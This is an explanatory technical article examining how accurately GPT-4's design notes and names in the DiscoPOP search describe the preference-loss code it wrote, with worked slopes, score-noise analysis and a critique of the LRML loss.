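# How faithfully language models explain the loss functions they propose

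## Loss functions, stated rationales and what counts as a faithful explanation

Language models now propose loss functions, the formulas that other models are trained to minimize, and usually explain in writing why each one should work. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write a design note for each of about a hundred candidate losses in a search known as DiscoPOP. In POISE, the system behind *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), language-model agents propose reinforcement learning algorithms and reflect on why each one did well or badly. Researchers rely on these explanations when they decide which losses to trust and what to try next. A convincing explanation can still misdescribe the code, credit the wrong feature for a gain, or leave out what led the model to the idea.

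No published study appears to have measured how often language models faithfully explain the losses they propose, across many such losses. Most of the evidence comes from comparing the models' published explanations with the published code and scores, which requires some knowledge of what common losses compute.

### What a loss function does

A language model has billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program runs an example through the model, and the loss function scores the result with a single number, the loss, where lower is better. The program then uses calculus to find the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. These steps depend only on the slopes, so adding 5 to the loss on every example would produce the same trained model. An example changes the model more when the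 loss is steeper, and not at all when the loss is flat.

### Preference losses

Preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a human rater preferred. Training starts from two copies of one model. The program updates one copy and freezes the other, the reference model. For each pair it computes the log-ratio difference

ρ = [log π(preferred) − log π_ref(preferred)] − [log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected)],

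where π is the probability that the trained model gives to an answer and π_ref the probability that the reference model gives to it. So ρ measures how much more the trained model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer from −53 to −50 and lowered that of the rejected answer from −58 to −60. Then ρ = 3 − (−2) = 5. At the start of training the two copies are identical, and ρ is 0 for every pair.

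Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that several published preference losses share the form f(βρ), where β is a constant that scales ρ. The table gives three choices of f, including direct preference optimization (DPO), the standard preference loss. The slopes were calculated for this reference, and the numbers are for β = 0.05, the value Lu and colleagues fixed in their search.

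| Loss | f(βρ) | Slope at ρ = 0 | β = 0.05, ρ = −40 | β = 0.05, ρ = 0 | β = 0.05, ρ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + exp(−βρ)) | −β/2 | −0.044 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − βρ) | −β | −0.050 | −0.050 | 0 |
| Exponential | exp(−βρ) | −β | −0.369 | −0.050 | −0.007 |

All three slopes are negative at ρ = 0, so the first training step pushes ρ upwards, towards the preferred answer. Tang and colleagues require a negative slope at zero for any f. Away from zero, the losses differ. However badly the model ranks a pair, the DPO slope never gets steeper than β, while the exponential slope grows without limit. The hinge loss goes flat once ρ reaches 1/β, which is 20 when β is 0.05 and 2 when β is 0.5. This is one way to see why a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model, because a smaller departure is enough to lower the loss.

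*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, explains the gradient of its loss in similar terms. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. The paper also reports a test of part of this explanation, in which the model could degenerate without the weighting.

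### Group relative policy optimization

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each, for instance 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. Training then needs an advantage, a number for how much better or worse than expected an answer was. The older method PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, often about as large as the first, to supply the expectation. The company DeepSeek dropped that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

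A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

where r_i is the reward of answer i and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive for large changes in a single update, and a penalty discourages drift from the reference model. As Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, point out, PPO already had the clipping and the penalty, and what GRPO changes is the way rewards become advantages.

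Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. If four answers in a group of eight are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, the correct answer gets +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38 (the arithmetic was again done for this reference). Dividing doubles the advantages on the evenly split question and triples them on the hard one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division favours questions on which the answers vary little in correctness, but that without it a question that nearly every attempt fails loses weight, even though the rare success on it may be a valuable signal. A proposed loss that changes the denominator therefore changes how much weight each question gets, whatever name or purpose the model gives to the change.

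### How a search produces losses and reasons

In a search for new loss functions, a language model proposes a loss as text and code, a program trains a model with it, a benchmark scores the trained model, and the score goes back to the language model with a request for another loss. Lu and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to answer with the fields "thought", "name" and "code", in that order. When a unit test found that the code did not run, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. The researchers used each valid loss to train a model for about 30 minutes on eight graphics processors, and a GPT-4 judge then graded the model's answers on the benchmark MT-Bench. The GPT-4 that proposed the loss received the result as a single number, called the fitness.

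A single overall score gives little information about what caused a result. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) explains that, for evolved programs in general, a proposing model given only the full code and an overall score has to work out which earlier edit helped. In that study, records of how each component had changed made the search faster and led to better programs. POISE adds a stage of written reflection on the results, but *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* presents its explanations of mechanisms as hypotheses and reports no controlled tests of which component produced each gain.

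GPT-4 wrote each "thought" before the loss had been coded or used to train a model. Each rationale was therefore a prediction about the loss, though GPT-4 could base it on the scores of earlier candidates.

Current models make such predictions with moderate success. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave five models 269 ideas for improving or worsening a machine-learning solution, along with the code changes, and asked them to predict the resulting score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49) and got the direction right for 82% of the ideas. The weakest, Kimi K3, got the direction right for 69%. All five underestimated large effects. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (mid-2025) found off-the-shelf frontier models no better than chance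 at picking the more successful of two research ideas, but the tasks differ too much for the two results to measure progress directly. The 82% may also overstate how well a model would predict results in a search for better loss functions, because Bansal and colleagues requested harmful changes for half of their ideas, and the direction of those is probably easier to predict than that of changes meant to help. A model can also predict that a change will help without being able to identify which part of it helps.

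### Three kinds of accuracy

A rationale is accurate about the code if it describes correctly what the code computes. It is accurate about the cause if it names the feature that produces the gain, and accurate about the model's own reasons if it reports what led the model to make the proposal. An invented loss shows how these come apart. Suppose a language model proposes

f = m · log(1 + exp(−2βρ)), with m = 0 if ρ < −100 and m = 1 otherwise.

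This is DPO with β doubled, plus a mask m that discards pairs on which the trained model is very badly wrong. Suppose the loss beats DPO, and that retraining reveals why: the gain survives without the mask and disappears when β returns to its usual value. Suppose finally that the model simply copied both features from the highest-scoring candidate in its prompt. An experimenter found this out by giving the high score to a different candidate, whereupon the model copied that one instead. The model might have attached any of these rationales:

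| Rationale | The code | The cause | The model's own reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The loss doubles β and discards pairs with ρ below −100. Those pairs are mislabelled, so discarding them will raise the score. The idea comes from robust statistics." | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Doubling β will raise the score. The mask halves the weight of pairs with ρ below −100. The idea comes from robust statistics." | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
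| "I copied this from the best candidate so far. It caps the loss on pairs with ρ below −100, and the cap will raise the score." | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Many readers would find the story about mislabelled data the most convincing of the three. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this quality plausibility and distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and they warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

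Faithfulness in their sense means accuracy about the model's own reasons, and it is the hardest of the three to establish. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a language model has no access to the process that generated its answer, so its explanation is unlikely to come from introspection. They also doubt the usual test, in which researchers change the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Models answer differently from run to run, and an edit as trivial as removing a comma can alter the result. The experimenter in the invented case would need to repeat the swap many times before trusting the result. Someone who only wants to use the loss doesn't need to know the model's own reasons, but will go wrong if the explanation is inaccurate about the cause.

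### Checks on a rationale

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that any check on an explanation must be able to refute it. A check that no explanation could fail doesn't support any of them. The same paper draws on the view that a causal explanation is a set of claims about what would happen if something were different. For example, "The mask raises the score" implies that the score would be lower without the mask, and an experiment could show this to be false.

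Checking the code for unused variables takes a few minutes. If a program computes a quantity that never reaches the loss, that quantity cannot affect training, and a rationale based on it is wrong about both what the code does and what causes the result. Even a well-written rationale needs this check. In a code experiment in *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), a system trained to explain programs wrote fluent text that described a different algorithm from the one in the code, even where its short structured claims about properties such as running time were correct. The system's training had not rewarded the text for matching the code, so the result can't be used to estimate how often today's leading models make this error.

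Working through the algebra takes a little longer and reveals features that cancel out or duplicate something familiar. Dividing ρ by a "temperature" of 0.5 just doubles β, though it sounds like a new component. Dividing GRPO's advantages by their group's standard deviation a second time has no effect, because the first division already made that standard deviation 1.

Plotting the slope shows which examples a loss emphasises, again without any training. At ρ = −40 the exponential loss is about eight times as steep as DPO, and at ρ = 40 the two slopes are almost equal. A reader can check a claim about "focusing on difficult pairs" against this plot. The plot should cover the values of ρ that occur in real training, because a feature like the invented mask may lie in a range that hardly any pairs reach.

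To show that a feature raises the score, researchers need ablation, in which they remove or replace one component, train again and compare the results. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) is a good example, although it studies an algorithm for games such as poker rather than a loss. The researchers evolved the algorithm with Gemini 2.5 Pro and named it Volatility-Adaptive Discounted CFR, after a component that tracks fluctuations during the computation. They measured exploitability, which is how much opponents could gain by playing the best possible replies. Removing the volatility component made exploitability about seven times worse on the games used in the search, but only about 7% worse on held-out games (both converted from logarithmic scores). Removing a plainer feature, a delay of 500 iterations before the algorithm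 starts to average its strategies, made it about a hundred times worse on the held-out games. The name the researchers chose therefore refers to a feature that contributed almost nothing on the held-out games.

Removing components one at a time can mislead, because components that evolved together can depend on each other. In their results on held-out games, removing either of two secondary components alone made the algorithm slightly worse, yet a version stripped down to three core components was about a quarter less exploitable than the full algorithm.

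Li and colleagues could run each version once because their algorithms involve no chance. Training a neural network does involve chance, and the check that takes the most computation is to repeat the runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the order of the data and other chance events. Whole searches can be checked the same way. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared three search strategies on five tasks with 40 seeds each, where published work typically uses one. On a task about planning data broadcasts, the strategy that ranked last with one seed ranked first with 40. On a scheduling task, two of one strategy's 40 seeds led to programs that scheduled only one transaction out of a hundred. The scoring code did not detect this, and the best of these programs scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. Attributing that gain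 to better scheduling would have been wrong.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

A benchmark score measures quality plus some noise, so a search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate tends to select for lucky noise as well as quality. Suppose K losses are equally good and each score carries independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation e. The best score then exceeds the true quality by κe on average, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives κ as about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. For a hundred, κ is about 2.51 (calculated for this reference). If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of a hundred equally good losses would look about 5 points better than it is, on average.

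Real differences between the candidates reduce this error but don't eliminate it. If the candidates' true qualities have standard deviation s, Hu and Tang's formula gives an average overstatement of κe²/√(s² + e²). With sixteen candidates and both s and e at 2 points, the overstatement is 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 if the candidates were identical.

Hu and Tang also measured the effect in practice, in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better. With 16 test items, reused in every round, the final score exceeded accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, it did so by 1 to 5 points. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 items never used for selection removed the average bias from the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The loops changed prompts and trained nothing, so these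 figures do not apply to loss functions, but a loss search that keeps its best candidate selects in the same way.

This kind of luck can also distort an ablation. If researchers compare the winning loss's original score with new scores for its stripped-down versions, every component will seem to matter, because the original score benefited from luck that retraining doesn't reproduce. To find out which components help, researchers also have to retrain with the complete loss, using new seeds, and use those results in the comparison.

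## GPT-4's design notes in the DiscoPOP search

The DiscoPOP search left an unusually full record of a language model explaining its own loss functions. Lu and colleagues printed the log of one complete run, in which GPT-4 made 18 proposals, each with a note (the "thought"), a name and code. Four failed the unit test, and the log gives scores for the other 14. The paper also prints the code for the seven best of the roughly 100 losses the researchers evaluated. Only one of those seven, PADLL, appears in the printed run. For the other six, the only record of GPT-4's rationale in the paper is the loss's name and the comments in its code.

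When checked against the code and the scores, GPT-4's notes look much less reliable than Sakana AI suggested when it announced the results. The company wrote that the thoughts clearly indicate an intelligent process and that the names summarize the ideas in a "surprisingly accurate" way. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its mistakes are a poor guide to how often current models go wrong, but they show what kinds of mistake to look for.

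### The prompt and the score

The system prompt instructed GPT-4 to act as a machine learning researcher, to be creative, and to refer to earlier literature where possible. It also stated that β was 0.05. The first message listed four known losses with their code and fitness: DPO (7.8875), the hinge loss (7.88125), IPO, which uses a squared error (7.84), and KTO, which was inspired by prospect theory (7.603). GPT-4 received no training curves or values of ρ. Fitness depended only on the code, so mistakes in GPT-4's notes did not affect it.

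Each candidate loss was used to train a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, in a single run, on about 7,000 preference pairs. According to the model card of Sakana AI's *DiscoPOP-zephyr-7b-gemma*, each of eight processors handled two pairs at a time, and the program combined 128 pairs into each update. Two passes through the data therefore make about a hundred updates. Several of the losses below calculate an average or a variance over the batch, which probably contained just two pairs.

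MT-Bench has 80 questions with two turns each, so the fitness is an average of 160 grades. One extra point on one answer raises it by 0.00625, which is the gap between DPO's score and the hinge loss's score in GPT-4's prompt. DBAQL, the highest-scoring loss of the search, reached 7.978. That is 0.090 above DPO, or about 14 points more than DPO's total of 1,262.

### Near-copies of DPO

Some of GPT-4's proposals barely differ from DPO, which makes them useful for judging how much the scores vary by chance. Another way to write DPO is −log σ(βρ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid function. GPT-4's first proposal subtracts a margin of 0.1 from ρ. In its note, GPT-4 justifies this by reference to support vector machines, older classifiers in which a margin creates a buffer between two classes. But the code multiplies the result by β, so the input to the sigmoid falls by only 0.005 and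 the loss's slope at ρ = 0 becomes only a quarter of a percent steeper. The score still fell by 0.178, twice DBAQL's lead over DPO.

GPT-4 described a later proposal, "decaying weights", as giving less weight to older samples because the model's recent decisions may reflect its current state better. But the code weights each pair by its position in the batch, which is unrelated to age. All the answers in the dataset also existed before training began, so none are recent decisions by the model. With two pairs in a batch, the code assigns weights of 0.9 and 1, then divides both by their sum. This roughly halves the loss, but the AdamW optimizer adjusts its steps for the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor has almost no effect. In practice, the proposal is DPO with a small, arbitrary difference in weight between neighbouring pairs.

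The table adds a second DPO model, which Hugging Face had trained and published earlier.

| Loss | Difference from DPO | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, trained by Lu and colleagues | None | 7.888 |
| DPO, Hugging Face's model | None | 7.810 |
| Margin of 0.1 | Sigmoid input shifted by 0.005 | 7.709 |
| "Decaying weights" | Weights of 0.9 and 1 within a batch | 7.872 |

These four scores have a mean of 7.82 and a standard deviation of 0.08 (calculated for this reference, like the other figures below that concern slopes and formulas). Four scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but if it is about right, the best of a hundred losses as good as DPO would score about 0.20 above their true quality by luck alone. DBAQL scored 0.16 above the mean of the four, so chance could explain its first place. Another proposal in the log scored 6.425, which is too far below the mean for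 chance to explain.

GPT-4's "temperature" loss divides ρ by 2, which is identical to halving β. According to GPT-4's note, this softens the model's probabilities, which should help where overconfidence is undesirable. That is true in ordinary calibration, where the temperature is applied after training. When the temperature is part of the training loss, the model can compensate by doubling ρ, and minimizing the loss favors doing so. Halving β therefore lets the model move further from the reference model, which is nearly the opposite of the effect described in the note. Although β is one of DPO's main settings, halving it changed the score by only 0.019, about a tenth of the change from the margin, which does almost nothing to the loss.

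Other researchers have found MT-Bench too coarse for such comparisons. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) measures separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. MT-Bench scored 22.6%, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard, the benchmark the paper introduces. *SimPO* (2024), which proposes another preference loss, warns that small differences between methods on MT-Bench may be random, probably because the benchmark has few questions and grades each answer on its own. The grading also varies. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) gives an example in which the same model got a 5 and a 4 on one question.

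### How GPT-4 read the scores

GPT-4 drew a lesson from almost every score, and it misread some of them. After the margin loss scored 7.709, it wrongly wrote that this loss had outperformed the hinge loss and IPO, which had scored 7.881 and 7.84. Later it added the logistic and hinge losses together, got 7.7375, and wrongly wrote that the sum had "slightly outperformed" DPO, whose higher score of 7.8875 was in the prompt.

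In four other notes, GPT-4 treated a score below DPO's as encouraging. Each score was higher than the previous valid candidate's, so GPT-4 may have been comparing each result with the last one. A loss that emphasizes hard examples scored 7.841, up from the previous candidate's 7.601, and GPT-4 concluded that prioritizing hard examples "has some merit". The temperature loss scored 7.869, and GPT-4 suggested better-calibrated probabilities as the reason for its "positive impact". GPT-4 was explaining improvements over DPO that did not occur, since only PADLL beat DPO among the 14 valid losses in the log.

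The lessons GPT-4 drew also conflict. It proposed squaring the logistic loss because this might penalize wrong predictions more smoothly, but the squared loss is about four times as steep as the DPO loss at ρ = −40. After the squared loss scored badly, GPT-4 blamed "excessive penalization of difficult samples", which fits the code much better than its original explanation did. Yet in the same note, it then proposed a loss that puts extra weight on difficult samples.

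### Low scores with a different cause

The lowest score in the log, 6.425, belongs to a loss with a mistake in its code. GPT-4 wanted to try label smoothing, which trains the model as if each preference label had some chance of being wrong. Its first version failed the unit test because it returned one average instead of a value for each pair. GPT-4 diagnosed that error correctly. But while repairing it, GPT-4 also changed the second half of the formula, and the repaired loss is

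f = ½[−0.9 log σ(βρ) − 1.1 log(1 − σ(βρ))].

This loss is lowest where σ(βρ) = 0.45, or ρ ≈ −4, so it trains the model to slightly favour the rejected answer. Its slope at ρ = 0 is positive, which violates Tang and colleagues' basic requirement for a preference loss. The version that failed the unit test had its minimum at σ(βρ) = 0.905 and would have been sound. GPT-4 did not identify any of this and concluded that label smoothing "may not align well" with the objective of training on human preferences.

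Correctly implemented label smoothing does no such damage. When Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, compared it with plain DPO on two other models, the MT-Bench scores differed by at most 0.1. GPT-4 had attributed the damage to label smoothing when the cause was an error in its own code, and it never returned to label smoothing in that run.

The "adaptive margin" loss shows how much a little algebra can reveal. Write a for the trained model's log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and b for the same difference in the reference model, so that ρ = a − b. GPT-4 subtracted a margin of |a| − |b|, in the hope of penalizing confident mistakes more heavily. If a is positive, the input to the sigmoid becomes

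a − b − (a − |b|) = |b| − b,

which no longer contains a. The slope is then zero, and the pair teaches the model nothing. If a is negative, a appears twice, as if β had doubled. The loss therefore does concentrate on mistakes, but it also drops every pair in which the trained model already finds the preferred answer more probable. It scored 7.519, and GPT-4 suggested that the margin had introduced "too much variability or penalization". A more direct explanation is that the loss ignored part of the data, although nobody has retrained with that defect removed.

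GPT-4 later attributed a score of 7.525 to a static margin, but that margin was again 0.1, too small to matter. The same proposal had made a larger change, which GPT-4 does not mention in its next note. It replaced the comparison between the two answers with two separate terms, one raising the probability of the preferred answer and one lowering the probability of the rejected answer.

The last loss in the log, which scored 7.331, multiplies a logistic loss by how far the model's log-probabilities have moved from the reference. GPT-4 described this as tying the loss to the model's certainty. The model has not moved before the first update, so the loss starts at zero, its lowest possible value, and training cannot reduce it.

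### The quantile losses and PFL

All seven losses the paper lists beat DPO on MT-Bench, but four did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, which the search had not used. On this benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a trained model's answers with another model's, and the score is the percentage of the trained model's answers that it prefers. The table gives results for the five losses discussed here. Its last column comes from a separate experiment in which Lu and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and compared the summaries with ones that people had preferred.

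| Loss | MT-Bench | Wins against GPT-4 (%) | Wins against the starting model (%) | Wins against human-preferred summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, trained by Lu and colleagues | 7.888 | 11.2 | 78.7 | 88.3 |
| DPO, Hugging Face's model | 7.810 | 12.0 | 75.8 | – |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.7 | 72.1 | 84.7 |
| AQL | 7.953 | 11.1 | 76.3 | 81.9 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.1 | 81.1 | 88.5 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.6 | 79.3 | 85.0 |
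| PFL | 7.900 | 8.2 | 68.3 | 79.8 |

Three of the losses have names that refer to quantiles, but none of them uses one. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the data falls, and the median is the best-known example.

DBAQL stands for Dynamic Blended Adaptive Quantile Loss. Its code calculates a "moving quantile" and never uses it, so half of the name describes a line without any effect. The working part is

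f = s · log(1 + exp(−βρ/0.9)) + (1 − s) · exp(−0.9βρ), with s = σ(Var[ρ]),

where Var[ρ] is the variance of ρ over the batch. A variance cannot be negative, so s lies between 0.5 and 1. As the variance grows, s approaches 1, the exponential part disappears, and the loss becomes DPO with β = 0.056 instead of 0.05. This happens quickly. When the two values of ρ in a batch differ by 4, the variance is 8 and s is 0.9997.

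DBAQL beat the starting model less often than either DPO model did in the held-out results, which is a reason for caution about calling the best loss of the search DPO under another name. The difference may come from the start of training, when all values of ρ are still close together and the blend is still changing. The program also calculates slopes through s. Near ρ = 0 the logistic part is about 0.69 and the exponential part about 1, so training can lower the loss by raising s, which it does by driving the two values of ρ apart. If they are 0.5 and −0.5, the push from this effect is about four times as strong as the ordinary push towards the preferred answers, and for the pair at −0.5 it points towards the rejected answer. In a run of about a hundred updates, even a short phase of this could matter. Nobody has tested whether it did, and with one training run per loss, DBAQL may also have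 been unlucky. GPT-4 didn't mention this effect in the loss's name or in the code comments.

AQL, the Adaptive Quantile Loss, uses a "moving quantile" that barely changes. The code starts it at 0.5 for every batch and updates it to 0.5 + 0.01(σ(mean of ρ) − 0.5), which always lies between 0.495 and 0.505. It then subtracts this number from ρ and multiplies by β, so the adaptive part changes the product by at most 0.00025. AQL is a real alternative to DPO, but it is in effect a fixed blend of the logistic and hinge losses, with more of the hinge loss for pairs that the model ranks correctly.

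In AQFL, the Adaptive Quantile Feedback Loss, the corresponding number does vary, but it is not a quantile. The code multiplies the standard deviation of ρ by the average of σ(−ρ), which is close to the share of pairs ranked wrongly, and then adjusts the product slightly. For a batch with ρ = 30 and ρ = 10, the result is 0.05, while every quantile of those two values lies between 10 and 30. Pairs whose ρ is far from this number get mostly the logistic loss, and pairs whose ρ is close to it get an even mixture of logistic and hinge. Despite its misleading name, AQFL did well on AlpacaEval and had the highest score against GPT-4 on the version that corrects for answer length.

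The comments in the code for PFL, the Policy Focused Loss, correctly describe how it halves the loss on pairs that the model gets right and doubles it on pairs that it gets wrong. They don't mention that GPT-4 also omitted β, a larger change that has the same effect as raising β from 0.05 to 1. As a result, the hinge loss, which PFL uses for the wrong pairs, goes flat at ρ = 1 instead of ρ = 20, so the emphasis on those pairs ends almost as soon as training begins to correct them. The code tests whether a pair is correct by comparing the raw probabilities of the two answers. Longer answers usually have lower probabilities, so a pair can count as wrong just because the preferred answer is longer. A large β keeps a model near its starting point, which would fit with PFL having the worst results in the table on every test except MT-Bench. Lu and colleagues noticed the missing β and restored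 it for a later experiment on film reviews.

### PADLL

The Performance Adaptive Decay Logistic Loss is the best case for GPT-4's rationales. It grew out of the misread result for "decaying weights". That loss had scored 7.872, which is below DPO and only 0.003 above GPT-4's previous best, the equivalent of half a point on one answer. GPT-4 called this a "slight increase" and took it as a sign that emphasizing recent samples can help. It then proposed making the decay depend on how the model performs on each pair, with less weight for pairs that are "heavily mismatched with the reference", because these might be outliers or errors. The resulting loss is

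f = 0.9 · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) if ρ ≥ 0, and 0.45 · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) if ρ < 0.

Nothing in it decays. The 0.9, which the code still calls "base_decay", is left over from the previous loss, and as a constant factor it has almost no effect under AdamW. What matters is that pairs with a negative ρ count half as much as they do in DPO. The code therefore follows the central idea of the note, which is to trust suspicious pairs less, but it does not single out the heavily mismatched ones:

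| ρ | Slope of DPO | Slope of PADLL |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | −0.044 | −0.020 |
| Just below 0 | −0.025 | −0.011 |
| 0 | −0.025 | −0.023 |
| 40 | −0.006 | −0.005 |

A pair just below zero loses half its weight, even though the model has almost no preference between the two responses. Among pairs below zero, the loss is still steepest for the worst mismatches, as in DPO. A loss that treated extreme disagreement as a sign of error would flatten out far below zero.

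In held-out evaluations, PADLL won more often than DPO in both AlpacaEval comparisons in the table above and about equally often on summaries. Its length-corrected score against GPT-4 was 14.9%, compared with 12.8% for the DPO model that Lu and colleagues trained. However, Hugging Face's DPO model scored 14.7%, so PADLL's 2.1-point gain is only slightly larger than the 1.9-point difference between two models trained with the same loss.

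The next entry in the log is another reason for doubt. GPT-4 added a margin of 0.2 to PADLL, which shifts the sigmoid's input by 0.01 and moves the threshold for halving the weight from ρ = 0 to ρ = 0.2. The two losses differ noticeably only for pairs between those thresholds. All pairs start in that range, but a factor of one half shared by every pair matters little under AdamW. The new version scored 7.6125, which is 0.33 below PADLL. GPT-4 suggested that the margin had been "too punitive" on correct predictions near the boundary, but the code reduces the weight of those predictions. Unless the first few updates matter far more than they seem to, chance strongly affected at least one of the two scores.

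No published experiment appears to have tested GPT-4's reason for PADLL directly. The closest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who worked partly with the same dataset. They ranked its pairs by how badly separately trained models did on them, and found that leaving out the hardest pairs improved DPO. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, so they concluded that label errors were not the main cause. But if a third of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would correct that third and make the other two thirds wrong, so the result only makes it unlikely that most were wrong. Their comparison on another dataset, UltraFeedback, is stronger evidence. Correcting the labels that a separate reward model judged to be wrong raised a Mistral model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 15.1% to 15.4%, while training on the easier half of the data raised it to 27.1%.

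Gao and colleagues think the hard pairs are too difficult for the model to learn. In their tests, the best share of the data to use rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. This rise fits the idea that difficulty depends on the model, whereas label errors would be the same for models of every size.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, arrived at a similar loss for yet another reason. They multiply the DPO loss by σ(βρ) raised to a small power, which reduces the weight of pairs that the model ranks wrongly. They argue that DPO training focuses largely on such pairs but rarely corrects them. Their loss raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 48.2% to 54.7% with a Llama model and from 20.6% to 22.5% with a Mistral model. The opposite weighting, which emphasizes wrongly ranked pairs, did worse than DPO. These results make it more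 plausible that PADLL's central feature helps, and they count against GPT-4's earlier remark about the merit of prioritizing hard examples.

So GPT-4 may have picked a useful feature and given the wrong reason for it. An experiment with deliberately reversed labels could show which explanation is right. If PADLL works by discounting mislabeled pairs, its advantage over DPO should grow as researchers reverse more labels, and nearly disappear on pairs whose labels several careful raters have confirmed. If it works because the hard pairs are too hard for the model to learn, the advantage should remain on the confirmed pairs and shrink as the model gets larger.

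## The DiscoPOP loss and the explanations offered for it

The search is known as DiscoPOP, but the name properly refers to one loss function it produced, which GPT-4 called the log ratio modulated loss, or LRML. LRML ranked sixth of the seven listed losses on MT-Bench, but Lu and colleagues singled it out after the held-out evaluations for its performance there and its "unconventional properties". It has lasted better than the other six, and Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training tool, still lists it as an option.

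GPT-4's design note for LRML is in neither the paper, which prints the log of a different run, nor the code repository's README. Only the name and the comments in the code, which Sakana AI presented as the model's own, remain of GPT-4's rationale. The researchers wrote the longer explanations of why LRML works. These explanations can be checked against the code and the scores, just as GPT-4's notes can, and several do not match.

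### The code and its comments

LRML mixes the logistic loss used in DPO with the exponential loss:

f = (1 − w) · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + w · exp(−βρ), with w = σ(ρ).

When the model strongly favours the rejected answer, ρ is far below zero, w is close to 0, and LRML is nearly the same as DPO. When the model strongly favours the preferred answer, w is close to 1 and LRML is nearly the exponential loss. The switch is quick because w depends on ρ itself and not on the much smaller βρ. The exponential part has a weight of 5% at ρ = −3 and 95% at ρ = 3.

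"Log ratio modulated" is a fair name for this loss, but one comment in the code is less accurate. It describes the mixing weight as based on "log ratio magnitudes", while the code uses the signed value. If w depended on the magnitude of ρ, badly ranked pairs would also get the exponential loss, and the slope at ρ = −40 would be about eight times as steep as it is. Neither the name nor the comments explain why such a mixture should train a better model.

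The paper's description also has a sign error in one line of its formula, which multiplies the logistic part by w − 1 instead of 1 − w. The formula above follows the code.

### A first push towards the rejected answer

The logistic and exponential losses both fall as ρ rises, so one would expect a mixture of them to fall too. But the exponential loss is the higher of the two. At ρ = 0 it is 1, while the logistic loss is 0.693. As ρ rises through zero, LRML moves from the lower curve to the higher one, and for a short stretch this climb outweighs the fall of both curves. The slope at ρ = 0 is

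0.25 × 0.307 − 0.0375 = +0.039,

where 0.25 is the slope of w, 0.307 is the gap between the two losses, and −0.0375 is the average of their own slopes (calculated for this reference, like the other slopes below). The slope of DPO at the same point is −0.025.

LRML has a local minimum at ρ = −2.37, where the loss is 0.786, and a local maximum at ρ = 1.44, where it is 0.878. Between these two points, training lowers the loss by lowering ρ. Above the maximum, the loss stays higher than 0.786 until ρ reaches about 4.8.

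Every pair starts training at ρ = 0, which lies inside this stretch, so the first update makes the rejected answers more probable relative to the preferred ones. Under AdamW, this update is nearly the reverse of DPO's first update. LRML and GPT-4's faulty label-smoothing loss both break Tang and colleagues' rule that a preference loss must slope downwards at zero. The label-smoothing loss was lowest at ρ ≈ −4, so training would not move ρ away from that point. LRML, however, keeps falling towards zero as ρ grows, so a model that gets past the local maximum can keep lowering its loss by increasing ρ.

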